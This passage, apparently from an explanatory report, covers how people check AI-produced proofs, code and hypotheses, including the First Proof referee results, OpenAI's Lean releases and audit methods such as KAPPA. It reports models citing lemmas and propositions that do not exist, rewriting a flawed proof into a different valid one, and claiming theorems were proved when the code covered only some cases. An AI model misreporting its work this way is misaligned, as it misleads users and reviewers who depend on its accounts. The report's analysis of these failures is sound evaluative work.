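| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

If the first two verdicts count as a pass, 44% of the solutions passed, and at least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The seven-in-ten figure is relevant to someone who can send a question to four systems and have referees pick the right answer. A user who asked only ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have received an acceptable answer half of the time.

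ProofCouncil produced nothing on one problem because of errors on OpenAI's side, and the Momus team reported that technical faults corrupted parts of its run. ProofCouncil passed six of the nine problems it answered. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed four of the same nine at about one thirtieth of the cost.

The choice of problems affects these rates in both directions. In April, the organisers tried the candidate problems on several models for up to 30 minutes each and kept ten that none of the models solved. Unfiltered research questions may be easier. But each problem came with a human proof of at most eight pages, and many open questions may have no short answer. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the pass rate is already out of date.

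### Where the rejected solutions went wrong

One of the ten problems is simple enough to show the pattern. Someone splits a stake among several independent bets, each of which wins with probability $p$, so on average a share $p$ of the stake is on winning bets. The problem is to find the values of $p$ for which the chance of having at least that share on winning bets is $p$ or more, however the person splits the stake.

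For $p = 0.4$ the answer is no. With three equal bets, at least two have to win, and the chance of that is

$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352,$$

which is less than 0.4. Anyone can check a counterexample like this one. It is much harder to prove that the inequality holds for a small $p$ and every possible split.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system both tried to prove it using two lemmas that they attributed to published work, but the cited works don't seem to contain either lemma. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the lemmas in the UCLA solution. A slightly weaker version of the corresponding lemma in ChatGPT's solution is an open conjecture, probably at least as hard as another, famous conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. Both solutions handled the easier parts correctly.

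ProofCouncil proved the inequality only for $p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4$ and so on, and for some values of the form $2/k$. It passed because its results were correct and partly new, so a pass did not always mean a complete answer. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved it only for $p$ up to $10^{-46}$.

Referees reported the same fault in solutions to other problems. The solutions covered routine steps in great detail but the hardest one too briefly, often with the remark that it followed from "standard arguments". In at least seven of the 19 rejected solutions, the decisive step relied on a citation that did not support it. In one, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem, but that paper contains no such statement.

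A patient reader who knew little geometry could have noticed that something was wrong in that paper. Finding other errors required a specialist. One problem asked whether a certain random process could have more than one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if it held for every starting point, although it holds only for almost every one. Its solution called this property the "key point", and the editors say a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the mistake. ProofCouncil, which mostly uses the same underlying model, solved the problem with a new argument that all three referees rated essentially flawless.

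The editors' summaries mention six rejected solutions in which the model admitted that its work was incomplete or showed signs of having noticed a problem. Such a warning is worth taking seriously, but its absence is weak evidence that a solution is correct, because the editors mention no warning for most of the rejected solutions.

Referees also found correct solutions hard to check. One judged a proof essentially flawless but wrote that its technical arguments were so tangled and unmotivated that checking it line by line was "quite difficult". Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. In a proof written by a person, an apology or an unusually careful lemma often marks where the author struggled, so the reader knows to slow down there. AI-written proofs tend to present easy and hard steps equally smoothly.

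### Reviews that include the failures

Tao warns that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't say how many attempts or how much human help a result took. (He helps lead the UCLA team whose system First Proof tested.) Two studies avoid part of this problem by working through a whole collection of open questions.

Google DeepMind researchers used a website that lists hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, they ran a system based on Gemini on 700 problems marked as open, as Feng and colleagues describe in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). The system checked its own answers and put forward 212 as potentially correct. Human graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of them:

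| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the question he meant | 13 | 6.5% |

Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The answers to the other five, 2.5% of the 200, seemed to be new. The model was much weaker than current ones, but all 200 answers had passed an automatic check before human reviewers rejected most of them.

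In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) used newer models and a random sample. They drew 200 conjectures from 200 recent mathematics preprints and gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol. They then gave the conjectures it left unresolved to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and left 75 conjectures unresolved.

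A fresh copy of the model that produced each answer then reviewed it, and about 105 answers (84%) passed. No specialist checked them, and Jenne and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as counts of solved problems. The reviewing copy may miss the same errors as the copy that wrote the answer. If the DeepMind graders' rates applied here, about 33 of the 105 answers would be technically correct and seven would answer the intended question. The true numbers are probably much higher with newer models, but nobody has measured them.

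Many of the counterexamples depended on the exact wording of the conjectures. The models refuted one conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has only one element, and another conjecture with a graph that has only one point. An author who forgot to exclude such cases could fix the conjecture by adding a few words. Some refutations included the qualification "exactly as stated" and a suggested repair to the conjecture. A user who words a question loosely could likewise get an answer that is correct for the literal question but doesn't help with what they meant to ask.

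The failed attempts typically contained five to eight proved statements, and Jenne and colleagues write that reading them gives the impression that the model had almost solved the problem. But neither an attempt's length nor its number of proved statements predicted whether the next model would succeed. In one later attempt, the model reported that a central inequality in the previous attempt was false. A long answer with many apparent intermediate results is therefore no more likely to be close to the truth than a short one with few.

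### From one checked proof to 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's releases in 2026 differ mainly in how much human review came with them. On 20 May, the company announced a counterexample to a conjecture Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected the largest possible count to grow barely faster than $n$. The model found arrangements in which the count grows at least as fast as $n^{1+c}$ for some fixed $c > 0$.

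The mathematicians Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted a shorter version of the argument on the day the company announced the result. They had checked the argument and traced its main ideas to earlier work. They must have begun reading before the announcement, so the review took longer than the dates suggest. Readers outside the field could then rely on five named specialists as well as the company. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, report that the result entered the literature within weeks.

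On 1 August, OpenAI released ten results, most of them on problems that had been open for decades. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the arguments to an unreleased version of its Astra model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a formal proof of each result in Lean. A Lean proof shows that the formal statement is true, but a specialist still has to confirm that the statement means what the paper claims. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the project's files describe the formal proofs as "agent-reviewed", so AI seems to have done this checking.

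The fourth result soon led to a dispute. Mathematicians can build a von Neumann algebra from a group, but the algebra may lose some of the group's structure. Alain Connes conjectured that the algebra still determines the group if the group meets two conditions. OpenAI claimed to have found infinitely many different groups that meet both conditions and share the same algebra.

Within a day, an anonymous-looking critique claimed that these groups fail one of the conditions, which would make them irrelevant to the conjecture. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and commenters found an apparent error in the critique. It also seemed to be machine-generated, and the institution named on it appeared to exist only as a website. According to Kallel and El Louadi, some people then asked language models which side was right. Anyone outside the field who did this was relying on AI to judge between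 two apparently AI-written arguments.

Kallel and El Louadi expect such disputes to become normal, because formal checking takes few resources and specialists are scarce. Specialists are indeed scarce, but one dispute among ten results is weak evidence for the prediction. Neither of them works in the field, and they take no position on whether OpenAI's construction is correct.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reviews of the ten results and found no confirmed error in any main theorem. They are also outsiders, and the reviews come from their own project. Some reviews checked only part of an argument, and three results, including the Connes counterexample, had only one review. One reviewer of the eighth result, on the volume of convex bodies, asked for major revisions because the analysis was too compressed to verify.

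The same record contains a false alarm, in which a reviewer thought the sixth result had confused success with failure in a probability. The manuscript had a bar over one symbol, meaning "not", and the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the project withdrew it after someone looked at the original page. Users who paste text from a PDF into a chatbot to have it checked run the same risk.

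Later work by other mathematicians gives better evidence for some of the August results:

- Zhou found a different counterexample to Connes's conjecture, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It consists of one pair of groups, so it supports the claim that the conjecture is false but not OpenAI's claim about an infinite family.
- Song proved a stronger version of the seventh result, on how hard it is to approximate a problem about grids of points. If Song's proof is right and uses the same definitions, OpenAI's weaker theorem follows.
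- Fournier-Facio, and separately Kun and Thom, used the method of the third result to build new examples, which required them to understand how it works.

With independent work of this kind, a conclusion no longer depends on a single proof. But mathematicians who use the same model could repeat its mistakes, much as two chatbots can give the same wrong answer.

*Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) describes a far larger release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A small group of specialists could not digest that many papers the way Alon and his co-authors had digested one. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London at the end of October complained that AI companies were flooding the field with papers that people could barely read, according to Hindustan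 Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

Smaller collections have the same problem. Tao notes that the Erdős problems website already holds dozens of AI-written proofs. Many are probably right, but no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of the proofs, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to judge them.

### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. A Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a consistent piece of mathematics and that it has a property called a mass gap. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it.

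The committee released the proof a month later, on 25 November, along with all the other material it had received. The accompanying statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), describes what the review found. A computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, so the committee mainly checked whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

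The committee could make this check without understanding the whole proof. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions in the Lean version with the standard ones. On 10 November, they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. The material they released on 25 November is labelled "unassessed".

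The mathematical physicist Peter Woit disputes that the result solves half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), he quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes "weak existence" proofs unless they also establish further properties of the theory. A weak existence proof shows, roughly, that a series of approximations has some limit but establishes too little about its properties. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the description with Edward Witten, sits on the committee that approved the result, and Witten has called it a "very important milestone". This praise doesn't answer Woit's objection, because a theorem can be a milestone without meeting the conditions of the prize.

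After the full release, Woit wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the committee's assessments mainly confirm that the Lean code matches the claims in the text. He also called the first assessments of OpenAI's related claims about other theories "highly incomplete". His language is harsh, but he does not claim to have found a false step in the proof. The disagreement is about what the theorem establishes, and a non-specialist can't settle it from the Lean code.

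Secrecy slowed review. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the company set up a group of mathematicians in September to advise it on releasing results. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) reports that this group called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills details. Douglas and colleagues defend a short, fixed delay because their review found real shortcomings, but they have suspended such delays until physicists agree on a policy. For about two weeks, the public had no way to test the company's claim. Outsiders could examine the formal proof once the Lean code came out on 10 November, but the written proof was not available until 25 November.

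### Whether a correct answer is new

A correct proof may already be in the literature. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the answers rather than solving the problems itself, and Weil deleted his post. Finding the papers was still useful, and the answers were easier to trust because other people had already published them.

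Users face the same ambiguity whenever a model gives an answer without its source. DeepMind's Erdős study warns of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without recognising it. For example, the geometer Richard Schwartz adapted one problem in the second First Proof batch from his own proof about paper Möbius bands, and three systems solved it by translating his published argument. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places and reused his labels, but never cited it.

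The missing citation was unfair to Schwartz and made the solution harder to check. A reader who knew where the argument came from could have compared it with a published, refereed proof and concentrated on the differences. Referees flagged missing or wrong references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions.

Asking for citations helps but has a drawback. When Jenne and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for precise citations, it gave an average of 3.3 per answer, not counting the paper that the conjecture came from. It also searched the web heavily, and some answers seemed to focus more on the literature than on the problem. The searches showed that other preprints or revised versions had already settled nine of the conjectures for which the models gave proofs. Jenne and colleagues had filtered the conjectures twice to remove settled ones, so a user's quick search could easily miss such cases too.

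Unpublished work is harder to trace. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *The New York Times*. Laboratory tests can check whether the enzymes work as described. Who discovered them depends on what the group told Claude and when, which a search of the published literature can't show. More generally, if a model's surprising answer matches something a user typed into it earlier, the match doesn't independently confirm the answer.

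### A test outside mathematics

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

Authors are well placed to judge an attempt at their own question, since they know which approaches fail and what evidence would be convincing. They may also prefer their own approach to a different but valid one. Referees at First Proof had less room for that preference, because a proof is either correct or not, whichever route it takes. The two-paper study is too small to give an error rate, but it shows that an agent can complete the technical work and still produce research that specialists reject. Working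 code and finished experiments are therefore not enough to validate a conclusion.

### What review costs

The First Proof referees met for two days. If all 30 worked on both days, they spent 60 expert-days on 39 solutions, which is about 1.5 expert-days per solution, or 3.5 for each one that passed. These rough figures leave out the editors' time and any work after the meeting.

Producing the solutions could cost far less than reviewing them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions cost about $12 each. At an assumed $50 an hour, a day and a half of review costs $600, or 50 times as much. For the random conjectures, all three attempts together typically cost about $3.

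At the First Proof rate, reviewing OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 expert-days, or five years of one person's working time. The work would have to be divided among referees from many specialties, because each manuscript needs reviewers who know its field. The review could go faster than this estimate because specialists can reject some bad answers quickly and formal proofs save them part of the work. It could also go slower, because some of the manuscripts are probably longer or harder than the First Proof solutions, which were limited to 12 pages.

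Expert review also takes more work when most answers are wrong. DeepMind's graders judged about 15 answers for each one that correctly solved the intended problem, and 40 for each one that also seemed to be new. A user who wants a specialist's opinion can reduce the work by sending one answer instead of many, along with the exact question, the step that seems hardest and the source cited for that step. If the user checks the source first, the specialist may not need to review a proof like the one that relied on a nonexistent Proposition 9.1.

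## Checks by proof software, tests and experiments

Proof software, program tests and laboratory experiments can show that an answer is right without anyone having to trust the model that produced it. But each checks one precise version of the answer, and someone has to make sure that this version matches the question. Models often get that step wrong. In a study of software repairs, only 56% of the formal specifications a model wrote passed an audit.

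### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, introduce it with a very simple claim: if a number $\rho$ is less than 1, then $1-\rho$ is greater than 0. One Lean proof has two steps:

1. Mathlib, Lean's library of standard definitions and theorems, contains the fact that $0 < a-b$ exactly when $b < a$. With $a = 1$ and $b = \rho$, this turns the goal $0 < 1-\rho$ into $\rho < 1$.
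2. The new goal is the same as the assumption, so nothing remains to prove.

Lean expands these steps into a complete record of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Lean treats a statement as a data type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof is like checking that a value is a whole number where a program expects one.

The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. A model may submit a thousand wrong proofs first, which takes computing time but doesn't make the accepted proof less reliable. If a reviewer accepted even 1% of wrong proofs, a model that kept trying would probably get one through. Users still have to trust the kernel, but it is small, many people have examined it, and independent versions can repeat the check.

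A Lean file can still contain gaps. The placeholder "sorry" lets any step pass without a proof, and an author can add axioms, which Lean takes as true. A standard command exposes both by listing everything a theorem assumes. OpenAI's August release of ten results passed this test, with no "sorry" and only Lean's three standard axioms.

Translating a proof into Lean can also expose a gap that readers missed. Mejari and colleagues tried this with a textbook lemma about recovering random noise $e$ from a measured signal $v$. Suppose the signal at each moment is the current noise minus half of the previous noise:

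$$v(t) = e(t) - \tfrac12 e(t-1).$$

According to the lemma, the noise can be calculated from the present and past signal. But if the noise is $e(t) = 2^{-t}$, the signal is always 0, and the noise cannot be recovered from it. The textbook's proof had reordered an infinite double sum without justification, and Lean would not accept the step without one. Mejari and colleagues found the counterexample themselves. They also proved that the lemma holds with probability one for the noise the textbook assumes, so the error was small.

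### What a Lean certificate leaves open

"The proof has been verified" can mean several things. Kallel and El Louadi distinguish whether the proof follows from the axioms, whether the formal statement means the same as the informal claim, and whether the result matters. The proof software's kernel settles only the first.

A formal statement can differ from the intended claim in a detail as small as word order. "Every lock has a key that opens it" is a much weaker claim than "one key opens every lock". Kallel and El Louadi describe a slip of this kind in specialists' years-long work on Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. A constant in one bound could vary from packing to packing, although the intended statement used the same constant for all packings.

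People who know the field have to judge whether a result matters, because a model could produce many correct, accurately translated theorems that nobody has any use for.

### A valid certificate for a claim with a wrong proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give an example that needs only school algebra. The claim is that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1.$$

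The claim is true, but the proof they submitted to GPT-6 Astra factored the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and treated both factors as nonnegative. At $x = 0$ the left side is 1, but this product is −1. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, a square times a factor that is nonnegative when $x \ge -1$.

The model was asked to write the submitted argument as a proof that Lean would accept. It returned a valid proof with the correct factors. That proof establishes the claim but does not support the submitted argument, so a student would be wrong to take it as confirmation of their own work.

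This can happen because a model usually revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. If the original argument is wrong, Lean can accept only a different one. The model can change only the proof when a person has already set the formal statement, but it can also change the claim when it writes the statement itself.

How much a changed proof matters depends on what the user wants to know. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes checking the author's claim from checking the author's argument. Someone who wants to know whether the inequality is true needs only the claim checked, while a teacher marking the proof needs both checked.

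### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released Lean code and a paper by one of its models with a proof that a flow can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with parts of the code.

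One lemma in the paper concerns an equation with a known input $F$ and a solution written $N^{-1}F$. The lemma limits the size of the solution's derivatives. Let $\|F\|_{C^m}$ be the largest value that $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $m$ reaches. The paper and the closest theorem in the code then give these estimates:

$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Code: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

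The code proves a weaker result than the paper because it needs seven derivatives of the input to control two derivatives of the solution, while the paper needs only six.

The paper's version, with four extra derivatives, may well be right, but Lean has checked only the version with five. Both arguments break $F$ into waves, one for each point of a two-dimensional grid, and add up their sizes. At distance $r$ from the centre, the sizes shrink like $1/r^3$ in the paper's argument and like $1/r^4$ in the code's. The number of grid points near distance $r$ grows like $r$, so the paper's total behaves like the sum of $1/r^2$, which is finite.

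Bastounis and colleagues also document a second, larger mismatch in a later step, which shows that two solutions must have the same velocity. The paper bounds a pressure term using the size of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in the code also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place, and the code derives it by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also show conversations in which GPT-6 Astra's replies agree that there are mismatches. These conversations are weak evidence, because the prompts stated what the researchers suspected. The side-by-side comparison of the formulas is much stronger evidence.

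They conclude that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct, and that the paper needs ordinary peer review. They accept that the code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code reflects a real solution to the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

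That reply fits the evidence, but the proof people are reading is still uncertified. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether such a flow can break down, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate has to check it separately.

Reading the certified proof instead may not be practical. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much Lean proofs are shortened by proving a recurring step once and reusing it. Proofs in Mathlib achieved 73% of the possible shortening, and OpenAI's achieved 31%. Automated proof commands explain part of the gap, but among proofs that used none, the figures were still 86% and 55%.

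### Why no program can translate every text faithfully

Lean's conventions can give meaning to a meaningless claim. Bastounis and colleagues define $n$ as the smallest natural number for which $x_1 + x_2 = n$ has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, because $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$ is always a solution. They then set $r = 1/(n+1)$ and claim that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$.

In ordinary mathematics this claim is meaningless, since $r$ doesn't exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so $r$ equals 1 and Lean accepts the claim. Lean similarly treats any number divided by zero as 0.

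A careful translator would refuse to translate such a claim. That is easy in this example, but with more complicated equations no program can always tell whether the number exists. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Even a machine that could solve it would fail on some of these definitions. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no AI translator can preserve the meaning of every mathematical text.

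This result covers all possible definitions, so it doesn't mean that a translator must fail on any particular theorem. A translator could also add the assumption that the number exists and tell the user. The translation wouldn't be fully faithful, but the user would know what still had to be proved. For someone checking one answer, the list of misleading default values is probably more useful than the impossibility theorem.

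### How much people still have to read

The August release shows how little can be left to read. OpenAI put the formal statements in separate files from the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement meant to express Connes's conjecture is 223 lines long.

Those lines are harder to read than you'd expect from their number, because the twelve statement files define 218 terms of their own and a reader has to compare each one with its usual meaning. The Connes file defines 22, and the file for a result about grids of points defines 40, including its own version of the problem class NP. Kallel and El Louadi don't count how many of the 218 terms Mathlib already defines, so some of the local definitions may have been unavoidable.

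They also argue that no program can take over this reading completely. For a program to prove that the formal statement $S$ means the same as the informal question $Q$, someone first has to write $Q$ as a formal statement, $S'$, because a formal proof can relate only formal objects. Whether $S'$ means the same as $Q$ is the original problem again, so at some point someone has to read a formal statement and judge what it means. The argument comes from James Fetzer, who objected in 1988 that a proof about a program can't guarantee how a physical machine will behave.

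The argument implies that a judgement has to come at the end, but that judgement may be easy. Anyone who has learned a little Lean can see whether the inequality about $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is the right one. The argument also doesn't require a human judge. A language model can read both versions and give an opinion, though it may be wrong, as a person may be.

The case for human readers is therefore practical, based on how often models misjudge meaning. Bastounis and colleagues describe Meta's announcement in spring 2026 that AI had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks on meaning. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one of the books were formalised. A Lean user who looked through them wrote that he could not find a single one without a fatal error. This was a forum comment, not a systematic audit, but other users reported similar problems.

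### Ways to make the reading easier

Developers can use Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist. Many people have built theorems on those definitions, so a serious error would probably have shown up. Developers can check a new definition by proving familiar facts about it. If a definition of "prime" allowed 9, for example, an attempt to prove that 9 isn't prime would fail. The physicists who reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof wrote similar tests for its formal statement.

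It also helps to put the statement being proved in a separate file. OpenAI's release includes settings for Comparator, a program that confirms that a proof establishes exactly the statement in that file, so a specialist has to read only that file. Kallel and El Louadi propose that journals require a specialist to read the statement and record who did.

A user who can't read Lean could ask a model to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language, preferably in a new conversation without the original claim. This would probably expose a large change, such as "odd" becoming "prime", but it could miss a subtle one. For example, when translating the function for the smallest element, a model might write "the smallest $n$" and leave out the default value. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone still has to check the back-translation, so it can't guarantee that the formal statement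 matches the claim. It can still give a reader who knows the subject but not Lean something to compare with the original claim.

### KAPPA: following the author's own proof

A model that has to follow the submitted proof can't quietly replace it with a better one. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes a system that uses this principle to check statistics papers. One AI agent translates a theorem and each step of its proof into Lean. A second agent compares the translation with the paper before any proving starts, and the software then records a fingerprint of the statement so that later changes are visible. If the paper doesn't justify a step, the proving agent must leave a gap there. The system labels each result as verified, verified on listed assumptions, faulty or unfinished.

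In a demonstration, a short note claimed that $x^2 \ge x$ for every real $x$, because $x$ and $x-1$ "always have the same sign". The proving agent stopped at that step. Another agent then proved in Lean that the claim fails at $x = 1/2$.

She and Wang also ran KAPPA on the uncorrected versions of three published papers that had since been publicly corrected. It found the published error in all three. In one paper, the average of a quantity was supposed to never exceed 1. KAPPA constructed a case with a single coin toss in which the quantity is 3/2 or 1 with equal probability, so its average is 5/4. It also reported problems that aren't in the corrections, and She and Wang confirmed all of them by hand.

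They gave the same papers directly to the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, once with Lean and once as a plain chat:

| 23 results in three published papers | KAPPA | Model with Lean | Model in a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Proved in Lean as the paper states them, with no further conditions | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Verdicts with a hidden assumption, a narrowed statement or no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

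The plain chat was nearly as accurate as KAPPA, but it would have given its user much less to check the verdicts with. The model with Lean twice reported a theorem as proved when its code covered only some of the cases.

She and Wang built KAPPA and chose the papers. The study covers only 42 results, too few to estimate an error rate, and some of them come from four short papers that She and Wang wrote. The model may also have seen two of the three corrections in training. The third correction appeared after the training data ended, so that case comes closest to an unfamiliar question, but She and Wang knew about the correction when they decided which results to check.

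KAPPA's safeguards also caught mistakes by its own agents. One draft translation contained a false assumption that would have made the main theorem worthless, because anything can be proved from a false assumption. When agents summarised the results for authors, an independent check found between 9 and 25 problems in each first draft. A user who reads only the AI-written summary of a formal check can still be misled.

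### Fidelity audits for other kinds of check

When a model writes a statistical script or sets up a simulation, the software can also check something other than the user's claim. A statistics program can run a test correctly on the wrong subset of patients, and a simulation can give a precise solution for the wrong temperature. Eigner and colleagues propose a fidelity audit, which compares what the user claimed with what the software checked.

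The user writes down the claim, with its assumptions and numbers, and does not change it afterward. An auditor, which may be another AI model, lists which piece of code checks which part of the claim and describes in words exactly what each piece does. The auditor then changes one condition at a time and runs the check again. In the polynomial example, the auditor could replace $x \ge -1$ with $x \ge -2$. The polynomial equals −9 at $x = -2$, so the check should fail, and if it still passes, it did not test the condition.

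The audit has five possible results: a faithful check, a changed proof, a changed statement, a failed proof, or a case that nobody can decide. The Lean proof of the polynomial claim counts as a changed proof, and the Navier–Stokes estimate with five derivatives counts as a changed statement. If a claim is ambiguous, the system checks each reading separately and lets the user choose between them.

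Eigner and colleagues tried the mathematical version on an example with two claims. One claim was ambiguous, and the system refuted one reading and proved the other. This example shows what the method is for, but not how many mismatches an audit would miss.

### Tests and specifications for software

Running a model's code is often the easiest way to check it, but a test covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much tests miss on 500 real repair tasks from public software projects. Claude Opus 4.8's repairs passed all the hidden tests for 85.0% of the tasks. AI auditors then looked for inputs on which each repair behaved differently from the known correct one, and the share of tasks with repairs that passed both checks fell to 58.2%.

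The auditors therefore rejected about 32% of the repairs that had passed every test. (Ma and colleagues give this figure as 26.8%, but that is the rejected repairs as a share of all 500 tasks.) Some of the rejected repairs may be acceptable, because two good repairs can handle an unusual input differently.

A formal specification describes the required behaviour for every permitted input, and proof software can check that a program meets it. One of the 500 tasks concerned a plotting program that cut off part of a chart. Its specification requires the frame around the chart to contain every point and each side of the frame to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a program that always drew an enormous frame would pass.

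When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct specification, its repairs passed the hidden tests on about 95% of the tasks. When the model had to write its own, the rate was about 85%, the same as with no specification. In a separate test, AI auditors accepted only 46% to 61% of the model's specifications, depending on the proof software. The most common fault was that a specification correctly described some parts of the program but left out others that the repair had to change.

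Auditing a specification still helped predict whether a repair would succeed. In the repair experiment, the specifications the model wrote for itself failed the audit for 92% of unsuccessful repairs and 51% of successful ones. At an overall success rate of 85%, this implies that about 97% of repairs succeeded when their specification passed the audit, compared with about 75% when it failed.

All 500 tasks came from public projects, and the researchers already had a correct repair for each. A user asking for a new program has no correct version to compare it with. But before asking for the code, they can write down a few examples of what the program should do, including with unusual inputs such as an empty file, so that the tests aren't chosen to suit the model's program.

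### Testing AI hypotheses by experiment

Evidence that a drug works has to come from observation, not from a formal proof, so people have to turn a model's hypothesis into something they can measure.

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents one such case. Robin, a system of AI agents from the research organisation FutureHouse, searched the literature on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. The agents proposed that a drug might help by making certain cells behind the retina clear away more debris, and they suggested candidates. People tested these on cultured cells, and the agents analysed the results and suggested more drugs, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma. In the laboratory, ripasudil increased the amount of material that the cells took up.

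The experiment supports a claim about cells in a dish. Testing whether ripasudil protects patients' sight would take a placebo-controlled trial that measured their vision, because a drug can have a promising effect without helping patients. One drug, for example, suppressed extra heartbeats but turned out not to save lives.

Testing many candidates also produces lucky results. Suppose a laboratory tests ten useless drugs, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to work. The chance that at least one will seem to work is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Repeating the experiment with only the drug that seemed to work makes a lucky result much less likely, especially if another laboratory does it. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies for *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015). About 97% of the original studies had reported statistically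 significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did.

A large set of predictions gives better evidence about a model than one success does. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes and colleagues trained a model (not a chatbot) to predict which molecules stop the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*. Of the 99 highly ranked molecules they tested, 51 stopped growth, compared with only two of the 63 ranked lowest. This comparison shows that the model did far better than chance. Even so, almost half of its best suggestions failed, so nobody could have relied on any one of them without testing it.

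A negative result can be ambiguous too. A drug may fail in the laboratory because the hypothesis is wrong, or because the dose was too low or the cells were unsuitable. It helps to decide beforehand which result would count against the hypothesis, because otherwise a model or a person can explain away almost any failure.

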